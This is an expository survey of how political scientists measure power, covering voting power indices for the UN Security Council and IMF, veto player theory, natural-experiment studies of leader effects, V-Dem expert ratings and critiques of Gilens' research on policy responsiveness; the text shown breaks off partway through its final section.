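The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. A resolution needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (Rushdi and Rushdi, 2023) models this as a weighted game in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each elected member has 1, and the quota for passing is 39. If one permanent member refuses, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes between them.

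*Designing Stable Elections* (2020) explains how to count critical votes in the UN Security Council, which are the yes votes without which a resolution would fail. An elected member's vote is critical only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways. A permanent member's vote is critical if the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. The ten can vote in 1,024 ways, and fewer than four vote yes in 176 of them, which leaves 848. A permanent member's vote is therefore critical about 10 times as often as an elected member's. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) gives each permanent member's share of all critical votes as 0.1669 and each elected member's as 0.0165.

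Before its enlargement in 1965, the council had six elected members, and a resolution needed seven votes. By the same method, a permanent member's vote was decisive in 57 coalitions and an elected member's in 5, a ratio of 11.4 to 1. The enlargement therefore did little to narrow the gap between individual permanent and elected members.

For the Shapley-Shubik index, an elected member is pivotal only in ninth place, with all five permanent members and three elected members ahead. The eight members in front can stand in 8! orders and the six behind in 6!, so the index is

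84 × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.0019.

The ten elected members together have about 0.019 of the total voting power. The permanent members share the rest equally, so each has about 0.196, or 105 times as much as an elected member.

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices disagree because they weight the same critical votes differently, as Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) explain in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*. The Banzhaf index counts every coalition once, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives much more weight to a coalition of nearly everyone than to a mid-sized one, because there are few coalitions that large and each forms in many of the possible orderings of voters.

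| Members voting yes | Coalitions in which a given permanent member is critical | Coalitions in which a given elected member is critical | Contribution to the permanent member's Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 210 | 84 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 252 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 210 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 12 | 120 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 13 | 45 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 14 | 10 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 0.067 |

A third of a permanent member's Shapley-Shubik index in the UN Security Council comes from one coalition, in which all fifteen members vote yes. Each permanent member is critical to that coalition because the resolution would fail without its support. No elected member is critical, because the resolution would still pass if one of them withdrew.

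Choosing the weights means assuming how much members tend to agree. If each is 50% likely to favour a resolution, a permanent member is critical with probability 0.052 and an elected one with probability 0.005. If each is 90% likely to favour it, the permanent member's probability rises to about 0.66, while the elected member's falls to about 4 in 100,000. The Banzhaf index uses the 50% case. The Shapley-Shubik index averages over every level of support from 0 to 100%, with the same level for all members. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) argues that, read this way, the Shapley-Shubik index depends on an assumption about how people vote as well as on the rules.

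*Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) adds the Deegan-Packel index, which counts only decisive coalitions that need every one of their members. In the Security Council, these coalitions all have nine members. A permanent member belongs to all 210 of them and an elected member to 84, so the index gives a permanent member 2.5 times as much power. Abe points out that critics of a voting rule can pick the index that makes power look concentrated, while its supporters can pick the one that makes it look spread out.

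The choice of index can depend on what the vote is about. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) classes the Banzhaf index as a measure of "I-power", a voter's influence over the outcome, and the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of "P-power", the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize. Security Council members mostly decide whether something happens, so the Banzhaf index seems closer to the question of control, although its assumption that members vote as if by coin toss is hard to believe. All the indices give permanent members much more power than other members, but the size of the gap depends so heavily on the assumptions that a figure such as "a hundred times as powerful" can't be treated as a fact about the council.

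### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty. Its highest body is the Board of Governors, where 191 countries have votes that depend mainly on their financial contributions. The United States has 16.49% of the votes and Tuvalu, the smallest member, has 0.03%. Most decisions need 50% of the votes, but some important ones need 85%.

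The 2¹⁹¹ possible coalitions are too many to list, so Petróczy calculated Banzhaf indices with an algorithm that does not need to list them, and repeated the calculation for every threshold from 50% to 87%. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) instead assumes that only the decisive coalitions with the fewest members will form, because each partner then gets a larger share of the power. Its index treats these coalitions as equally likely and divides each one's power equally among its members. The analysis excludes Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, whose dealings with the IMF were suspended.

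| Country | Share of votes | Banzhaf, 50% threshold | Banzhaf, 85% threshold | Smallest coalitions, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.90% | 11.11% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.90% | 11.11% |
| China | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.90% | 11.11% |
| France | 4.03% | 3.70% | 2.89% | 10.79% |
| Luxembourg | 0.29% | 0.27% | 0.48% | 0.08% |
| Tuvalu | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0% |

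At the 50% threshold, the United States' share of voting power is larger than its share of the votes, while the other large members' shares of power are slightly smaller than their shares of the votes. Petróczy found that power matches votes most closely at a threshold of 58% or 59%. At 58%, the United States would have 16.93% of the power. Decisions would also be harder to pass, since only 26% of possible coalitions could pass one, compared with about half under a bare majority.

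The American figure of 23.26% depends on the assumption that countries vote independently. Petróczy gives the example of one voter with 20% of the votes and 300 small voters who share the rest. The large voter's Banzhaf share is 99.89%, while its Shapley-Shubik index is 24.92%. If each small voter decides by a coin toss, the small voters split almost evenly and the large voter nearly always decides the result. The large voter seldom decides it if the small voters tend to agree. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index partly because earlier work found that the Shapley-Shubik index understates the influence of the largest member in bodies like this. That finding is a reason to distrust the lower number, but it does not show that governments vote independently.

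Only the United States can alone block a decision that requires 85% of the votes, although the index puts it level with Japan and China at that threshold. If every other member agreed, an American refusal would leave 83.51% of the votes, too few to pass the proposal, while a Japanese refusal would leave 93.86%, which is enough. The index doesn't reflect this difference because nearly all randomly chosen coalitions that reach 85% only just reach it, so the loss of any large member would take them below the threshold. It therefore greatly understates the value of the American veto over proposals with broad support.

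Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues found that nine countries could form a majority, that only 77 of the 188 had an index above zero, and that the top six held 66% of the power. The count of 77 is probably too high. Luxembourg has an index above zero, but its 0.29% of the votes could not complete a majority of nine even with the eight largest members, which have about 47.7%. The three excluded countries have only about 1% of the votes, too little to explain the discrepancy. The finding about the top six still holds, because any majority of nine would need all of them, giving them six-ninths of the power, or 67%.

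### Veto players

A voting power index treats every proposal alike. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) instead examines which changes the people with vetoes would accept. In its theory, a policy can change only if every veto player prefers the same alternative to the status quo. The theory predicts less change when the set of such alternatives, called the winset, is small.

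Suppose two parties govern in coalition and the top rate of income tax is 50%. One party wants 40% and the other wants 45%, and each prefers whichever rate is closer to its ideal. The first would accept any rate between 30% and 50%, and the second any rate between 40% and 50%, so they can agree to cut the rate to as low as 40%. If a party that wants 60% joins the coalition, it will accept only rates between 50% and 70%, so the three cannot agree on any change. The two-party coalition could not change an existing rate between 40% and 45%, and adding the third party widens that range to between 40% and 60%.

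Adding a veto player makes change no harder if the new player's position lies between those of existing ones. A fourth party at 55%, for example, would prefer any rate that both the 40% party and the 60% party preferred to the current one. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". He therefore counts institutions, such as a president or a second chamber, and the parties in a stable governing majority, then removes those whose positions lie between the others'. A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority adds no obstacle, but one from the opposing camp may. A veto holder's power also depends on whether there is another legal route. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign the right-wing government's ordinances, the majority passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

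Tsebelis uses the Single European Act as an example of a fall in the number of veto players. Before the act came into force in 1987, any member government could in practice block European legislation. Afterwards, many laws needed only a qualified majority. Hundreds of proposals followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The rule change probably helped a great deal, but the governments had all agreed to it because they wanted a single market, so some of the legislation would probably have passed anyway.

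Statistical tests have given mixed results. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested the prediction that governments produce fewer significant laws when they have more veto players and those players are further apart ideologically. In data on 75 labour laws from 15 Western European countries, greater ideological distance was associated with fewer laws. When he analysed each type of government separately, however, the association was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, coalitions in which every party is needed for a majority.

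A much larger test reached a similar result. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) covered about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, using mainly more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. It found no support for the theory when all governments were analysed together, but minimal winning cabinets introduced fewer reforms when their most extreme parties were further apart. Governments of all kinds introduced more reforms when the economy was doing badly and when existing policy was far from what they wanted.

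This pattern makes sense if the parties in other cabinets are not true veto players. An oversized coalition can lose a party and keep its majority. A minority government needs votes from the opposition, so a list of governing parties misses some of those who can block a change. Tsebelis had argued that every governing party counts, because ignoring a partner is politically damaging and minority governments can usually find support on one side or the other. The evidence is against him on that point, but it supports the narrower claim that distance between those who can block a change makes the change less likely. However, a researcher who is free to revise the list of veto players after each failed test can make the theory fit almost any result.

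### Preferences, alliances and agendas

Voting power indices leave out what members want, whom they work with and who writes the proposals. Each of these can matter more than how many votes a member has.

Indices based on the voting rules deliberately leave out preferences. Abizadeh and Vetta distinguish a priori voting power, which comes from the rules alone, from a posteriori power, which also depends on what the voters want. The a priori figure is useful to people drafting a constitution, which may last for decades, because they cannot know who will sit in the council or what its members will disagree about. Leaving out preferences also avoids confusing success with power. Basteck and Lojkine (2026) note in *Power and freedom in mechanisms* that a person who always gets their way may have no power, such as a citizen who has no vote but happens to agree with the majority. Dahl's "chameleon"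 senator also always gets their way, but does so by voting with whichever side is winning. A measure based on how often people get their way would overrate both, an error that an index based on the rules avoids.

That is a good defence of using the indices to describe rules, but not of using them to forecast who will prevail next year, as people often do. Basteck and Lojkine themselves measure a person's influence by the outcomes that person could bring about given the others' preferences. This is closer to control over an actual decision, but it requires knowing those preferences.

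Banzhaf shares change when members refuse to vote together or form a bloc. According to *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes*, if two elected members of the Security Council refuse to vote yes together, each one's share falls from 0.0165 to 0.0150, while the share of each of the other eight elected members rises to 0.0206. The effect would be far larger if seven elected members always voted together, because no resolution could reach nine votes without them. The seven would have a joint veto as strong as a permanent member's, and the votes of the other three elected members would never change the outcome.

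At the IMF, members form constituencies, and each constituency's executive director casts their votes together on the smaller Executive Board. Petróczy cites work by Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues that treated coalitions of politically and regionally close countries as more likely. Under an 85% threshold, this work ranked the constituency led by the Netherlands above the United States. That is hard to accept as a ranking of power, since only the United States can block a decision alone, but it shows how much the results can change when countries are no longer assumed to vote at random.

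Agenda control is harder to include in power indices. Suppose that three people decide by majority between policies X, Y and Z. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y. X then beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. If everyone votes for the policy they prefer at each stage, the first person can get X by putting Y against Z and then the winner against X. The second person could get Y by starting with X against Z. All three have identical indices, but whoever sets the order of the votes can get their first choice. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when policies differ in more than one respect, a suitable series of majority votes can usually lead to almost any outcome.

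The calculation also omits proposals that never reach a vote. If nobody submits a draft resolution because a permanent member would veto it, there is no vote to count, much as Mayor Lee's commission in New Haven never had to reject a plan. The indices do show that the veto exists, which a record of votes cast might not.

Another weakness of the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices is that they give voters no credit for an outcome that has more supporters than it needs. If ten members vote for a motion that requires six, none of them is critical, so none gets credit for that result. Dahl's M has the same problem with the mayor and the bank, since the support of either would have been enough. Abizadeh and Vetta's "Recursive Measure" gives partial credit based on how often a voter would become critical as other supporters dropped out one by one. They tested it against five conditions that they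 think any measure should meet when some voters have vetoes. It met all five, while the Banzhaf index failed four and the Shapley-Shubik index failed two. The conditions are reasonable, but the result is weaker evidence for the measure because Abizadeh and Vetta chose the conditions themselves.

### Blocking and acting

Under most of these rules, far more groups can block a decision than can pass one. Of the 32,768 possible groups of Security Council members, only 848 could pass a resolution by voting yes, while 31,920 could block one by voting no. Passing a resolution takes at least nine members, but a single permanent member can block it.

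In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to prevent a decision from the power to initiate one. The power to prevent is the share of decisive coalitions that a member could defeat by leaving, and the power to initiate is the share of losing coalitions that the member could make decisive by joining. For a permanent member of the Security Council, the power to prevent is 100% and the power to initiate is 2.7%. For an elected member, the figures are 9.9% and 0.26%. *Voting in the European Union* notes that both are proportional to the Banzhaf index, so they rank the members of a given body in the same order. The index therefore does not show how much a member's power to prevent differs from its power to initiate.

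Reforms that spread power more evenly can widen this difference. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed expanding the UN Security Council to 11 permanent and 14 elected members. Abe measures concentration by summing the squares of the members' Deegan-Packel indices, which gives 0.081 for the present council. If resolutions in the larger council needed all 11 permanent members and any four elected members, power would be less concentrated, at 0.054. But six more countries would have a veto, and only about one in 2,100 possible coalitions could pass a resolution, compared with one in 39 today. Abe treats the ease of passing proposals as a separate property that still needs its own measure. One candidate is Coleman's index, the share of coalitions that can pass a decision, which Petróczy used for the IMF.

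Under Chin and colleagues' definition, control requires the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. A veto alone is enough only when the goal is to preserve the status quo. Someone who wants a new policy needs partners, however many vetoes they hold. The status quo also depends on how earlier decisions were written. A permanent member of the Security Council can end one-year sanctions by vetoing their renewal, but it can keep sanctions with no end date in force indefinitely by vetoing any resolution to lift them.

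## Natural experiments: how much individual leaders matter

A voting power index gives a seat the same score whoever holds it. To find out whether the holder matters, researchers look at what happens when one leader replaces another. If a country's policies and fortunes continue as before, the departed leader probably controlled little. The leader effect is the part of an outcome that would have differed if someone else had held the post.

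The leader effect is close to Dahl's M, but it compares a leader with a successor, whereas M compares taking a step with not taking it. The difference matters when the successor is similar to the leader. François Duvalier ruled Haiti as a dictator until he died in 1971, and his son took over. If the son had continued every policy, the leader effect would have been zero, even though both men held great power. Finding no change after a leader is replaced is therefore weaker evidence that the leader didn't matter than a change would be that the leader did.

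### Why researchers study deaths in office

Ordinary changes of leader are a poor test of how much leaders matter, because leaders often lose their posts over the outcomes that researchers want to explain. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and coups are rarer when growth is high. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that when a country's growth was one percentage point lower, a change of leader was half a percentage point more likely. If voters throw out a government after a drought causes a recession, and the rains then return, growth will rise under the new leader even if neither leader had any effect on it.

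Economic conditions can affect when a country changes its leader, which makes it hard to isolate the leader's effect on the economy. To avoid this problem, Jones and Olken studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or in accidents in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the state of the economy, so these deaths come close to an experiment in which chance decides when a country changes its leader.

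Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders who held power in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office, not counting 21 killed during coups. They excluded 28 assassinations, because trouble in the country might have prompted them, which left 77 deaths. Only 62 of these had enough growth data before and after the death. They also excluded five that came too soon after another leader's death in the same country, such as Lal Bahadur Shastri's in India, less than two years after Jawaharlal Nehru's. This left a final sample of 57 deaths, and heart disease was the most common cause. Leaders who died in office were about eight years older than the typical leader but otherwise similar, and growth in the previous year did not predict the deaths.

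### The test and its results

For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before it (PRE) with average growth in the five years after it (POST), leaving out the year of the death. Growth fluctuates anyway, so the two averages would seldom match even if leaders had no effect. If annual growth in a country has variance σ² and each year is independent of the last, the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/5. The test statistic compares the observed differences with that benchmark:

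J = (1/Z) Σ (POST − PRE)² / (2σ²/5),

where Z is the number of deaths and each country has its own σ². J should be about 1 if leaders do not matter and higher if they do. Squaring the differences means that improvements and declines both count, which is necessary because a death can remove a good leader or a bad one. The average change in growth was in fact almost exactly zero.

For all 57 deaths, J was 1.31. If leaders had no effect, chance would produce a value at least this high about 6% of the time (a p-value of 0.06). A second test, which ranked the change around each death against changes at other times in the same country, gave a p-value of 0.02. When Jones and Olken reran both tests as if each leader had died five years earlier, neither result was unusual.

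J also gives a rough size for the leader effect. Let θ be the extra annual growth under a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, and ρ the correlation in quality between one leader and the next. Then

J − 1 = 5θ²(1 − ρ)/σ².

With σ at 6 percentage points and ρ at zero, a J of 1.31 implies that θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. This effect is large and would be larger if successors tended to resemble the leaders they replaced.

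Jones and Olken then divided the leaders using Polity IV, a dataset that scores how democratic each country is. J was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats (p = 0.02) and 1.00 for the 22 democrats (p = 0.46). Among autocrats, the effect was strongest in the nine regimes without political parties, and the ranking test detected no effect in the 15 that had them. The pattern fits the sociologist Max Weber's view that individuals matter most where institutions do not constrain them.

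Monetary policy followed the same pattern. Inflation changed unusually after the deaths of autocrats (p = 0.01) but not detectably after those of democrats (p = 0.19). One likely reason is that many autocracies lack an independent central bank, so the leader's own views can determine how much money the state creates. The evidence on government spending and trade was weak or mixed. Armed conflict showed no unusual changes, but wars are rare enough that 57 deaths might not reveal an effect.

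### Assassinations that succeeded and failed

Jones and Olken had excluded assassinations because they are not random. But once someone has fired a gun or planted a bomb, luck plays a large part in whether the leader dies. In November 1939, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler left. Countries where an attempt narrowly failed can therefore be used to estimate what would have happened in countries where one succeeded if the leader had survived.

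In *Hit or Miss?* (2007), Jones and Olken applied this idea to assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than when the autocrat survived, and on average the shift lasted. Successful assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

The result on democracy suggests that some autocrats were personally preventing a change of regime, a form of control that would not show up in growth figures. The result needs careful interpretation because a leader who survives an attempt may respond with a crackdown, which would widen the gap between the two groups of countries even if the killings themselves changed little. An assassination can also set off events that a natural death would not.

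### Doubts about autocrats and democrats

The evidence for a difference between autocrats and democrats is weaker than the evidence that leaders matter at all. *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) points out that 22 democratic leaders may be too few to reveal an effect. A statistically significant result for one group and not the other also doesn't show that the groups differ. By a rough calculation, if the true J were the same for both, samples of this size would still produce a gap as large as the observed one (1.62 versus 1.00), in the same direction, about one time in eight.

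The result also depends on which version of the growth data is used. Jones and Olken used version 6.1 of the Penn World Table, a standard set of national income figures. Easterly and Pennings report that when Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2013 with version 6.2, they found the opposite, that democratic leaders affected growth and autocratic ones did not. A finding that reverses after a routine data revision can't support strong claims about which kind of regime gives its leader more control.

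Easterly and Pennings (2020) asked which individual leaders had made a difference to economic growth. They borrowed a method for judging schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores, which are a noisy measure of teaching quality. After removing the growth common to the region each year, they treated a country's remaining growth as the sum of a leader effect, a lasting country effect and luck. Across all countries, the standard deviations of the three parts were about 1.3, 0.7 and 4.6 percentage points.

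Because luck varies so much more than leaders do, most of an unusual growth record is probably luck. Easterly and Pennings therefore shrink each leader's record towards zero. Ignoring the country effect, the share that remains is

σ²(leader) / (σ²(leader) + σ²(luck)/T),

where T is the number of years in office. A leader who serves six years keeps about a third of the difference between the growth on their watch and normal growth, and one who serves three years keeps about a fifth.

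Easterly and Pennings found that only 44 of 646 leaders who served at least three years had an effect on economic growth distinguishable from zero. Sixteen of the 44 (36%) led established democracies, compared with 27% of all the leaders. Leader quality seemed to vary more in autocracies, but growth there was also nearly twice as noisy, which made good and bad leaders harder to identify.

Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first. Growth averaged 9.6% a year under him, and an estimated 3.3 percentage points of that were due to him. Deng Xiaoping is not on the list, partly because Chinese growth was erratic and was also high under other leaders. Emílio Médici of Brazil is on it, although many people credit Brazil's boom under him to his finance minister, Delfim Netto. The model attributes everything a government does to its leader, so even a reliable leader effect may be partly due to someone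 else.

The other 602 leaders may still have had an effect. In simulations where luck had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point instead of 5, 40% of leaders stood out. A growth record is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular leader deserves credit or blame for it.

### Shuffling the order of leaders

The political scientists Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test that uses every leader, however they left office. It works as follows:

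1. Calculate how much of the variation in an outcome seems to depend on who was in charge, by giving each leader their own average. The result, r², runs from 0 to 1.
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, firm or team, keeping each term the same length and in one block.
3. Calculate r² again for the shuffled terms.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that fit the outcome better than the true order does.

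Suppose that leader A served for two years, then leader B for one, and that annual growth was 5%, 5% and 1%. Each leader's average then equals growth in every year of their term, so r² is 1. If B had served first, A's term would have covered one year of 5% growth and one of 1%, and r² would have been only 0.25. Comparing two possible orders proves nothing, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more countries are included.

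Randomly shuffling leaders' terms is a necessary check because leaders can seem important when they are not. The identity of the mayor appears to explain 60.8% of the variation in employment growth across American cities, but it still appears to explain 60.6% when the terms are shuffled. This is because some cities grow faster than others for long periods, which makes whoever is in office seem responsible.

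| Post | Outcome | p-value | Estimated share of variation due to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 0.003 | 24% |
| Countries that were always autocracies | Economic growth | 0.053 | 23% |
| Countries that changed regime | Economic growth | 0.006 | 26% |
| Countries that were always democracies | Economic growth | 0.506 | None |
| US state governors | State revenue | Below 0.001 | 30% |
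| US state governors | Property crime | 0.038 | 18% |
| US state governors | Income | 0.239 | 16%, not significant |
| US mayors | Employment | 0.429 | 7%, not significant |
| US mayors | Violent crime | 0.690 | None |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | 0.411 | None |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 0.030 | 22% |
| American football coaches (NFL) | Wins | 0.015 | 21% |
| Basketball coaches (NBA) | Wins | Below 0.001 | 30% |

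Berry and Fowler's simulations for estimating these shares stopped at 30%, so the largest estimates may be too low. A one-standard-deviation increase in a national leader's quality is estimated to raise growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, almost the same as Jones and Olken's figure. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. A death in office may temporarily disrupt a country, which could look like a leader effect in Jones and Olken's test. The shuffling test can be unreliable if good results keep leaders in office, but in simulations with a realistic amount of this, its false positive rate for national leaders was about what it should be.

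The results for chief executives were the most surprising, since earlier research had credited them with large effects. Berry and Fowler examined nine outcomes at nearly 600 large American firms. Only cash holdings gave a significant result, and nine independent tests would produce at least one false positive more than a third of the time. Chief executives may still have power over their firms, because the test measures differences between leaders, and boards may choose people who would all make similar decisions. A firm run by someone picked at random might do much worse. The same could be true of democracies, if elections filter out the worst candidates.

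The test also seldom detects small effects, such as those of leaders who account for 5% of the variation in an outcome, and mayors were among the groups for which it had the least statistical power. New Haven's Mayor Lee could have had a great deal of influence over one downtown project without detectably affecting county employment figures.

### How experts score the limits on leaders

To compare leaders who face strong and weak constraints, researchers need to measure those constraints. A constitution describes only formal authority, so they ask experts what happens in practice. The largest such project is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts and covers over 600 features of political systems, some as far back as 1789. For its index of legislative constraints, experts judge, among other things,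 whether the legislature would investigate the executive if it suspected wrongdoing. Several experts usually answer each question, and a statistical model adjusts for those who are harsher or less consistent.

Other indices measure personal rule within autocracies. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built one from eight signs that a dictator has taken power from the party or the army, such as personally controlling the security services, promoting officers for loyalty and creating a private armed force. Such indices come closer to measuring one person's control than a general democracy score does, because a ruling party can deny voters any choice and still restrain its leader.

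V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in the world at the end of 2025, with 74% of people living in autocracies (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). In the United States, the score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest level in more than a century, while the scores for elections held steady. The country's overall liberal democracy score fell by 24%, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*.

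The global figures depend heavily on where V-Dem sets the boundary between democracy and autocracy. It classes India as an autocracy, and India alone accounts for about 18 of the 74 percentage points. V-Dem's 2025 report acknowledged the uncertainty by marking countries near the boundary as a "grey zone", as Democracy Without Borders noted. V-Dem also recalculates all past scores with each new edition, so a figure from an old report may not match the current one. The index has no natural unit, so a fall of a third does not mean that Congress lost a third of its power.

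A more serious concern is that a shared mood among experts may skew their scores. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert scores with things that anyone can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. Researchers at V-Dem replied that such counts miss the subtler ways governments now weaken their opponents, and that they found little evidence that their experts had grown more pessimistic. Both arguments have merit, but the disagreement affects conclusions about the global trend more than those about large, sudden changes such as the American one.

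The most serious weakness of expert ratings for studying control is circularity. An expert who sees a president get his way may conclude that the legislature did not constrain him. In 2025, Republicans held both houses of Congress, and Congress's constitutional powers did not change during the year. The experts had to judge whether members were unable, afraid or unwilling to resist the president. If experts infer weak constraints from strong leaders, a study that uses their ratings and finds strong leaders where constraints are weak has partly assumed its conclusion.

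### Growth, war and repression

Growth is a demanding test of a leader's control because it depends on harvests, world prices and the decisions of millions of people and firms. Jones and Olken describe it as a high bar. Effects are easier to find on outcomes that leaders control more directly. American governors affect how much revenue their states raise but have no detectable effect on income or employment. Sports coaches, who choose the players and tactics, have clear effects on results.

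Many of a leader's most important decisions barely affect measured growth. A president who dismisses a general or has an opponent arrested may not change national output at all. Even if American presidents have no measurable effect on growth, they have sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Easterly and Pennings concede that because their method counts only growth during a leader's time in office, it would understate the effect of leaders such as Nelson Mandela, who may have changed their countries permanently.

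A leader can also have a large effect on growth without controlling it. Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, has the worst record among the 44 leaders with detectable effects. Other countries responded to the coup with trade sanctions, and the economy shrank by 7%, 8% and 15% in the next three years. His influence on the economy was enormous, but there is no reason to think he wanted this result, so it does not count as control under Chin and colleagues' definition.

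In Iran, the effect of a decision that the leader controlled is hard to see in growth figures. Jones and Olken present the country's recovery after Ayatollah Khomeini's death in June 1989 as one of their most dramatic cases. But the war with Iraq had stopped the previous August, after Khomeini accepted a ceasefire he had long refused. Part of the recovery probably came from the end of the war, but anyone who only compared growth before and after his death would attribute it to his absence.

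## Statistical studies: whose wishes government policy follows

A leader who changes a country's policies may be carrying out someone else's wishes. To find out whose, political scientists compare opinion polls with what governments later do. They measure policy responsiveness, which is how much more likely a government becomes to adopt a policy as a group's support for it rises.

The best-known results come from the American political scientist Martin Gilens. In *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness* (2005), he concluded that when Americans with different incomes disagreed, policy was fairly responsive to the well-off and "virtually unrelated" to what people with low and middle incomes wanted. More than 8,250 academic works have cited this research, and it inspired many headlines about American oligarchy. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*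 (2026), the political scientist Peter Enns argued that one step in the analysis had produced the result, and that the data cannot show which income group the government listens to.

### How Gilens measured responsiveness

*Affluence and Influence* (Gilens, 2012) used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, Gilens estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income (called here the poor, the middle and the affluent). Few respondents have incomes at exactly those points, so he fitted a curve relating support to income and read the three values off it. He then checked whether the change took place within four years of the survey.

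In its simplest form, the analysis fits a line to these data:

chance of adoption = α + β × support.

The slope, β, measures how responsive policy is to the group's support. The intercept, α, raises or lowers the chance of adoption at every level of support. Gilens used a version based on log-odds, which keeps the predicted chances between 0 and 1. Across all the policies, β was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, both clearly above zero.

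These figures are hard to interpret because the groups mostly wanted the same things. Support among the affluent had a correlation of 0.84 with support among the poor and 0.94 with support in the middle. If the government had listened only to the affluent, policy would still have seemed to follow everyone else. (A correlation of 0.94 means that two groups rank policies in nearly the same order. The podcast Strength In Numbers described it as agreement 94% of the time, which is a different thing.)

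Gilens therefore kept only the policies on which two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. This left 723 policies for comparing the poor and the affluent. The slope was now 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. On these estimates, a policy's chance of adoption rose from about 20% to 47% as support among the affluent went from 20% to 80%. With the same rise in support among the poor, it rose only from 34% to 35%.

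### Interest groups and the average citizen

Gilens and Benjamin Page added interest groups in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using the positions of 43 prominent organisations on the same policies. Some of these organisations have mass memberships, such as trade unions and the National Rifle Association, while others represent business, such as the Chamber of Commerce and the American Bankers Association. Gilens and Page kept all 1,779 policies and used one statistical model to estimate the effect of each group's views with the others' held constant.

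Support among middle-income citizens had a coefficient of 0.64 on its own. In the combined model this fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy. However, the model explained only about 7% of the variation in which policies passed.

Ordinary citizens can get the policies they want without having independent influence. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), Gilens quotes his and Page's own statement that ordinary citizens "often win the policies they want", but because the affluent happen to want the same things. He was replying to Enns, who had argued that middle-income people should be about as satisfied with policy as the affluent. Gilens answered that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. In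 *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns pointed out that this comparison used 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Those 20 outcomes could still matter a great deal, because a count of policies gives a major tax cut the same weight as a minor regulation.

When two groups in a model have nearly identical preferences, the estimates of their influence depend on the few cases in which they differ, so small polling errors can lead the model to attribute one group's influence to the other. Gilens and Page tried to correct for errors that affected both groups' answers in the same survey. Without the correction, their model gave results that they called implausible. Enns found that the results depend heavily on the size of the correction and thinks theirs was almost certainly too large. Omar Bashir had already used simulations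 in 2015 to argue that middle-income people might be as influential as the affluent without the model detecting it. Gilens replied in *Simulating Representation* (2016) that this criticism was misplaced.

### What dropping policies does to the result

For years the combined model seemed trustworthy partly because a simpler method, which keeps only policies with a gap in support, had produced the same result. Enns mainly criticizes that simpler method.

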